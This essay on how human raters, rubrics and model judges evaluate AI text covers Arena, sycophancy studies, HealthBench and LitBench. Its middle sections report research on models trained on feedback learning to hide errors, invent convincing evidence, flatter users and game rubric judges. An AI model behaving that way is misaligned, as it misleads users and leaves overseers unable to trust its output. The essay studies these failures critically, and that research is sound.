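The 52% is much harder to interpret. If Surge's reviewers were always right and every vote had a clear winner, Arena's voters would have done no better than a coin toss. But the specialists who judged research reports for Hwang and colleagues disagreed with each other on 45% of pairs when ties counted as a separate verdict, so some of Surge's disagreements with the voters may be ordinary differences in judgment. Surge also has a commercial reason to find fault with Arena's votes, and a few striking mistakes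 can't show how common they are.

Surge AI says the raters for its alternative, Antidote, are experts who grade answers in their own fields, check the citations, run the code and spend up to several hours on a response. The requests come from the raters' own past work, so they often already know the outcome. In one case, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience checked an answer's citations and found that the papers were real but unrelated to its claims.

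This design gives raters more knowledge, more time and sometimes the actual outcome, the things that users of medical or business advice most often lack. It is less clearly an improvement for questions of taste, where Surge's experts would still have to show that they perceive something real in a story and that it matters to its readers. Antidote also uses different requests from Arena, so a difference between the two rankings could come from the requests instead of the raters.

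A fairer comparison would have Arena's voters and Surge's experts judge the same pairs of answers. An independent group could then check the factual claims. If the experts chose false answers less often, Surge would have good evidence for its main argument. The remaining disagreements would show where the two groups like different things.

### What "humans preferred it" leaves out

Arena at least publishes its method and some of its votes. Many smaller studies report much less. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that had asked people to judge long pieces of generated text. Five people checked the papers for 20 details that would help someone understand or repeat the evaluation, and more than half of the papers reported seven or fewer.

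Nearly all the papers (98%) named the quality being measured, such as coherence or relevance. But only about half included the guidelines given to raters, and only about half justified measuring that quality. Without the guidelines, a reader can't tell whether "coherence" meant that a story's events made sense or that its sentences ran smoothly.

The papers also often don't make clear who the raters were. Of those that gave some information, 50% used people they described as experts in the field, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors. An author who helped build a system may want it to win, and may recognise its style even without a label. Only 46% of all the papers reported how well the raters agreed.

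These figures cover only what researchers reported. Some may have given their raters excellent guidelines and left them out to save space. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, whether or not it was adequate, so the share of papers with good guidelines is probably lower than the share with any guidelines.

The size of the studies is another problem. Among papers that gave a figure, the median number of items judged was 170, and no paper included an advance calculation of how many were needed. Suppose people choose a new system's answer in 56% of 170 comparisons. The margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be below half. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures that would have shown this uncertainty.

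Even a large and careful study can support opposite conclusions about what humans prefer if it doesn't say who the humans were. In the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers preferred the quality of the prompted AI excerpts, while experts had the opposite preference. If they had recruited only one of these groups, they could truthfully have reported its preference as what humans prefer.

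## What happens when systems are trained to please a limited judge

A developer who trains a model on votes like those on a leaderboard is changing the model, not just measuring it. Meta appears to have tuned a version of Llama 4 for Arena's voters on purpose, but a developer who only wants a better model can do the same by accident. Training on evaluators' choices does nothing to protect a quality they can't perceive, and may reduce it.

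### Dividing a limited effort

Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between visible quality, which the evaluators perceive, and hidden quality, which they don't. In a short answer about a persistent cough, visible quality might be a clear, friendly explanation, and hidden quality might be the accuracy of the doses. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first unit achieves more than the tenth. If the system spends v units on visible quality, then

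total quality = √v + √(10 − v).

The total is highest when the system splits its effort evenly. Training pushes the system towards whichever split earns the highest reward, and that depends on how much weight the evaluators give to hidden quality.

| What the evaluators reward | Visible quality | Hidden quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities equally | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Hidden quality at half weight | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
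| Hidden quality at a tenth of its weight | 3.15 | 0.31 | 3.46 |
| Visible quality only | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |

If evaluators reward only visible quality, they see it rise by 41% while total quality falls by 29%. A more capable system can mask this loss. With twenty units of effort, all spent on visible quality, total quality returns to 4.47, so users might find each new model better than the last without learning how much better it could have been.

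In the second row, evaluators who give hidden quality half its proper weight lose only about 5% of the total, so an imperfect judge can still be useful. This result depends on the square roots, which make the first few units of effort on a neglected quality very valuable.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the general argument about employees who have several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks, strongly rewarding those will draw effort away from the others, and a fixed wage may work better. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect their pupils' curiosity. For a language model, the equivalent remedy would be to train it less hard on people's preferences.

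The harm disappears when visible and hidden quality rise together. Suppose half of the effort put into visible quality also improves hidden quality, perhaps because a model has to look up a dose before it can explain it clearly. Hidden quality is then √(10 − v + v/2). Putting all ten units into visible quality gives 3.16 + 2.24 = 5.40, the highest total of any split. The harm from training on preferences therefore depends on whether the two qualities compete in the kind of text being judged. They may compete in fiction, where the flashy phrases of DeepSeek's R1 take up sentences that could have developed a character.

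In this model, evaluators ignore hidden quality. Real evaluators guess at it, so a system can also earn a reward by influencing their guesses.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They consider an AI agent that works on a computer while the evaluator sees only a log of its output. The evaluator cares about what actually happened but has to estimate its value from the log, by averaging the values of everything that could have produced that log, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. The evaluator's choices between logs follow the Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses, with these estimated values in place of the scores. Given unlimited comparisons, a reward model trained on these choices learns how good the work looks to the evaluator instead of how good it is.

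One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time and a working installation is worth 10 to the user. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error message and −6 if the agent hides it, because the user then doesn't know that something needs fixing. When the log mentions neither success nor failure, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. Such a log therefore looks worth 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5 to the evaluator, which is better than the −4 for a visible error message.

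| What the agent does | How good it looks on average | How good it is on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Hides errors | 4.25 | 2 |

Training on this evaluator's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when evaluators overestimate the agent's work more than they would the best agent's, and the agent's work therefore looks better to them. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead.

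A suspicious evaluator causes the opposite problem. Suppose the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, and the evaluator takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent can then earn a higher reward by printing a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, making the work worse to keep people from underestimating it. They compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

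They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the agent that looks best isn't the one that is best. The proof starts from the fact that

how good an agent looks − how good it is = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If we replace the best agent with the best-looking one, apparent performance rises and actual performance falls, so the gap between them widens. That gap equals the judge's overestimates minus its underestimates, so it can widen only if overestimates grow or underestimates shrink. The first case is called deceptive inflation, and the second is called overjustification.

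The reader of a hospital leaflet is much like the evaluator with the log, because the page looks the same whether or not the model checked the dose. Inventing a reference to reassure the reader would be deceptive inflation. Listing sources on the first page to satisfy sceptics, and pushing the warning signs to the back, would be overjustification. The theory fits less well when a flaw is visible on the page, as with a stock image, but the reader lacks the training to notice it.

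The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the highest-scoring behaviour, and it doesn't show how large the losses will be. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the agent usually behaves and reasoned perfectly. In the example, someone who knew that the agent always tries the installation and always hides its errors would read a silent log as a failure. This is a reason to give evaluators a system's track record as well as its latest answer.

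Developers could also try to correct for what evaluators believe. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. But even a developer who knows those beliefs exactly may be unable to work out what the evaluator values. If two outcomes always look identical in the logs, the developer can't learn from the evaluator's choices which one the evaluator would prefer.

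### Do evaluators accept more wrong answers after training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). In one task, QuALITY, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. In the other, APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have answer keys, which let the researchers count the evaluators' mistakes but also mean that neither task is fully open-ended.

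Wen and colleagues trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on rewards meant to imitate human judgment. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena. For APPS, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

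Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | False positives before training | False positives after training | Rise in percentage points |
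|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the paper's summary are in percentage points. In relative terms, false positives rose by half or more. Evaluators' overall approval of the trained models' answers also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

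On QuALITY, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its error. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. On APPS, its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

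The evaluators made as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for matching the answer key, false positives rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible for the increase, rather than training in general.

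### Was the experiment realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and reran part of its experiment. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training does this, because its set-up left the QuALITY model with almost nothing to learn except persuasion.

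The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded right and couldn't check the answer. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the story, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens, while the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and about 86–88% didn't. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

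They then gave the full story to both models. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model with room for longer texts, which they also had reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy was little better than guessing. Unlike in the original set-up, however, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened stories alone can't explain the original result. The new model or the new instructions must also have mattered, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately.

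Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because a person with limited time can't check a long article either. They said that common training software also cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They hadn't instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

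Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices. That is slightly too strong, because a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what each model received.

The rerun covers only one of the three set-ups, in which the reward model was based on Arena votes. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. They found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of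 the effect, so their work casts less doubt on the APPS result than on the QuALITY results.

Evaluators did accept more wrong answers in the original experiment, but the criticism changes the explanation. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise it, the model can get a higher reward only by sounding better. In terms of the effort model, nothing it did could improve hidden quality. The corrected experiment went to the other extreme by letting the reward model read the story, which made correctness visible to the judge. In most real cases, which lie between these extremes, a capable model could find the right answer, but its evaluators have only a few minutes to check. To imitate this, a researcher would give the full story to the model being trained and only short extracts to the reward model, which neither team did.

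### An update that users liked

Developers have seen something similar in products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

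OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change of tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

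The expert testers noticed a real problem before they could say what it was, but one correct warning doesn't tell us how much weight to give such unease. We would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good, so it will have to accept some false alarms.

It is also unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI published no figures and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The company recognised the flaw within two days of the full release, partly from users' feedback, so it wasn't hidden from everyone. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer, but people might enjoy each compliment and still come to dislike a model that compliments everything.

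### Ratings that come before the consequences

Other harms may appear only after the user has rated the response. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower users, defined as giving them false beliefs, replacing their values or leading them to act against those values. For example, a model might agree that a user's relatives are spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

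Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reported a potential for severe distortion of users' beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of their value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and of their actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Users usually didn't resist the model's influence. Many asked it what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted the reply.

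Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were below average if users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, but still above average if they had adopted a false belief.

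The low ratings after regretted actions are less informative than they look, because Sharma and colleagues often identified those cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because we would expect them if people didn't know they had been misled.

People who click these buttons may also differ from other users, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks for a finished message to send to an ex-partner may give a thumbs-up because they got one, and it may have been a good message. Language models did the classification, and they measured the potential for harm, which may often not have led to actual harm.

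Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass these preferences on to Claude. They wrote 360 requests designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies and collected 32 replies to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best reply. Giving it more replies to choose from changed the rate of disempowering picks little. So a developer can collect feedback that favours such replies without its reward model learning to favour them strongly. But this reward model didn't discourage them either, and the requests were artificial.

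### How people rate sycophantic answers

Experiments can compare similar people who receive different styles of reply, which wasn't possible with the Claude ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

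Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots and choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions about tone. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

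These users may have known what they were choosing. In another of the team's studies, 391 people rated the support they got from a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support, but the two didn't differ significantly for practical advice and new perspectives. Feeling understood has value, so choosing the sycophantic chatbot isn't necessarily a mistake.

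However, people who choose a chatbot after a few minutes can't take into account effects they haven't experienced yet. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, comes from a measure the researchers had labelled exploratory, and didn't lead people to spend less time with others. If the researchers had told participants about this result and let them choose again, we would know more about their informed preferences.

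The most recent of these experiments, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), compares users' ratings with a model's accuracy. Naveed and Fain set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. They tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it out of 5.

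| Version | Still correct under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Users gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings for satisfaction (3.76) and trust (3.73), while the version without special instructions got 4.41 and 4.26. They also found the most accurate version the least respectful.

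These people were discussing matters of opinion and never saw the factual mistakes, so we can't conclude that they preferred inaccurate answers. The accurate version also had instructions to point out problems in the user's reasoning, and users may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. In a second study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise short emails complaining about headphones. Another model scored the final emails, and the scores didn't differ significantly between versions, so more agreeable feedback did no measurable harm, at least on this task.

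The ratings also didn't keep rising with sycophancy. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version without special instructions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies to personal and work conflicts on a scale from critical to extremely sycophantic. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and competence rose as its replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the replies became openly sycophantic.

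This seems to conflict with the preference for sycophancy that Cheng and Ibrahim found, but the studies may have tested different degrees of it. A chatbot that takes the user's side in a sensible tone could pass for an affirming one on the five-level scale. The setting may also matter, since flattery is probably easier to notice in a reply to a prepared scenario than in a conversation about one's own marriage.

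If people dislike only the flattery they notice, training on their ratings will favour as much agreement as users will accept without becoming suspicious, rather than constant praise. GPT-5.4-mini may already be close to that point. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test where 50% would be neutral. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programs written by their trained models, which contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. A drop in complaints about flattery therefore doesn't show that a model has become less sycophantic, because its flattery may only have become harder to notice.

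## Scoring text with rubrics and language models

Specialists are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a model writes, so developers try to capture their standards in a rubric or in a model trained on examples of people's verdicts. Neither is easy if experts rely partly on criteria they can't put into words, as the attempt to imitate nine graders of business proposals suggested.

### A rubric for a lasting cough

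Suppose a clinic wants to score a chatbot's answers to questions about coughs that won't go away. A doctor writes five criteria to use for all such questions and gives each one points, with negative points for something harmful. A common formula is

score = points earned / total of the positive points.

A user writes that they have had a dry cough for four weeks. They don't smoke, and their only medicine is ramipril, a blood pressure tablet they started last month. Answer A attributes the cough to a recent cold, asks whether the user smokes, suggests honey and hot drinks, lists warning signs and recommends seeing a doctor. Answer B explains that ramipril is a common cause of dry coughs. It tells the user to see their doctor about a different tablet, not to stop taking this one without advice, and to watch for the same warning signs.

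| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends seeing a doctor | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as coughing up blood | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks whether the user smokes | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests a way to ease the cough at home | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **25/25 = 100%** | **15/25 = 60%** |

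Answer B is better because it identifies the likely cause, but it loses points for not asking a question the user has already answered. The doctor could replace the smoking criterion with 10 points for mentioning ramipril. Answer B would then score 83% and Answer A 67%. But the new criterion would be useless for the next patient, who doesn't take ramipril, so the doctor would have to write a new rubric for each question.

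The same rubric can also overrate an answer. If Answer A recommended a hundred times the safe dose of a painkiller for the user's sore chest, it would still score 100%, because none of the criteria mentions doses.

The score also depends on the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also awards points for each harmful thing an answer avoids. Under that formula, a blank answer to the cough question would score 8/33, or 24%, instead of zero.

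### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical answers, in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI produced the conversations partly with models and partly by having people look for weaknesses, and selected difficult ones. It worked with 262 physicians, who wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria one at a time.

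OpenAI also had physicians check whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts. Two physicians judged nearly every case (one answer checked against one criterion), and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians' agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

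The usual measure of the judge is macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines how often the judge is right when it chooses "met" with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts it matches. A judge that marked everything as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a score of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer judge, and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another.

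Different judges can give the same model different scores. Gemma-4-31B gave one OpenAI model a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did, and 11.6 points higher on a harder subset. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Clearer questions should reduce disagreement, although this difference explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the rest came from momentary lapses.

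*ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a similar benchmark for Chinese medical models. Its judge had an average macro F1 of 0.826 against two groups of physicians that each made all 82,500 decisions. The cases and criteria differ from HealthBench's, so the higher figure may only mean that the decisions were easier.

### Errors that the criteria don't mention

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether health rubrics catch mistakes. They had another model copy answers by OpenAI's o3 and plant one error in each copy, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Then they scored each copy and its original with the same rubric and judge.

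| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Copy with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on physicians' real queries, has only about two criteria per question to HealthBench's eleven, so it has fewer chances to catch an error.

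The copy with the planted error sometimes scored higher than the original, probably in part because the judge was inconsistent. If this inconsistency favoured the original as often as it favoured the copy, the planted errors explain the original's higher score in only about 20% of HealthBench pairs.

Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

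Under HealthBench's rubrics, the original scored higher in 73% of pairs when the error was advice to wait, but in only 20% when it was a wrong dose. A physician writing a rubric can anticipate that an answer should send someone with chest pain to hospital, but can't list every wrong number a model might produce. The same physician would probably notice the wrong dose when reading the answer, so the rubric doesn't capture all of their expertise.

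Checking facts separately can catch some of these errors. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs with tied scores, using a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong.

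### Learning a standard from examples

A developer who can't write down what makes a story good can try to train a model on people's choices. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested how well existing models judge creative writing. Their WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length, so that judges would have to rely on qualities such as originality and style. However, the matching for length was loose, and the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

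The labels record the preferences of 11 annotators from a professional service, who had eight hours of training. They scored texts from 0 to 3, with 3 for creative work good enough to publish. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. A model is "correct" if it chooses the text these annotators preferred, so a reader who likes predictable stories might be marked wrong on many pairs.

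Random guessing would match the annotators' choice 50% of the time on average. On the 1,200 English pairs, it would rarely score below 47% or above 53%.

| Kind of judge | Average | Lowest and highest score in either language |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Fourteen prompted model judges | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Three reasoning reward models | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

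Unlike a standard reward model, a reasoning reward model writes out its reasons before choosing. The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues report for reasoning reward models in their summary is one model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and another of the three scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, so reasoning can't fully explain the high score. Reasoning also didn't consistently help the prompted judges.

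Scores can average near 50% even when some models aren't guessing, because models that tend to agree with the annotators' choices can offset models that tend to disagree. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, which is too low to be chance, so it tended to choose the texts that the annotators had rejected.

There are also problems with the standard reward models. Only four were tested, and Nvidia developed one of them, AceMath, for mathematics, so they are a small basis for a conclusion about reward models in general. AceMath's English scores also match another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. Leaving out one of the two sets would raise the average only to 53.5%, so this doesn't change the overall result.

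### Quality or popularity?

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,480 test pairs of human-written stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts and labeled the story with more upvotes in each pair as better. They excluded pairs with similar vote counts and required the winner to be the newer story, so that it couldn't have won by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had originally won 65% of the time.

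The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story in 73% of pairs. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. Training a model to write out its reasoning first lowered the rate to 72%, which is further evidence that reasoning doesn't always help models judge fiction.

Reddit users may upvote a story because it is beautifully written, or because it has a good joke or a well-known author. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes can reflect things other than writing quality. Three of the six prompts they wrote for the judges even asked which story would get more upvotes. But the votes partly reflect the writing, since features such as introspection and witty dialogue helped predict the winners.

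The evidence that the trained model learned a broader standard is weak. Fein and colleagues had it rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories. The participants preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two ordinary ones.

The model also did poorly on Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's five writing-quality tests, which rely largely on experts' labels. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Some of the failure may be because the tests mostly use AI-written drafts and edits, an unfamiliar kind of text for the model.

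LitBench therefore measures popularity with one forum's readers, which reflects quality only to the extent that those readers reward it. Researchers could estimate that extent by asking experienced editors to judge a few hundred of the pairs without seeing the votes.

### Biases of model judges

A model judge's verdict can depend on which text comes first. Researchers can measure this by swapping the two texts and counting how often the verdict changes. Fein and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always picked the first story would score 50%. Averaging keeps the order from favouring one of the stories, but it doesn't make the judge better at assessing their quality.

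Judges can also favour longer texts. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of stories they hadn't balanced for length, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The model learned this preference from readers' votes, so the bias may partly reflect what readers liked.

A model's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own writing highly may simply write well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses an equally wrong answer from a similar model. If the two rates are the same, the judge's mistakes probably come from the difficulty of the questions rather than a preference for its own text.

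Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of recognisable style by using no new prose. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, 30 times over. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but other judges also scored some of those selections highly. The preference shrank to 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

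The judges were also told that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this tendency. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution. But the experiment can't rule out a preference for a familiar writing style, because the selections contained no writing to recognise. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured models from their own family even when using a rubric.

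### Training against a rubric

A judge's mistakes matter more when a developer uses its scores to train a model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria the answers met in some runs, and a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in others. Three stronger models then checked the decisions.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model kept earning credit for new medical criteria, but all three stronger models rejected a growing share of that credit, from 39% early in training to 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer that didn't include the warning might still get full credit for "explains that ramipril may be the cause and warns against stopping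 it suddenly".

On HealthBench, an outside test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while its training score kept rising.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. We would expect this if the rubric measured some qualities but not others. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so it would be worth having physicians compare the same answers.

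Researchers have proposed changing the rubric before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random set of criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep tailoring its answers to the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Random omission can't add a missing criterion, and a repair can add one only if a person or a model identifies it.

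### When the people who made the labels missed something

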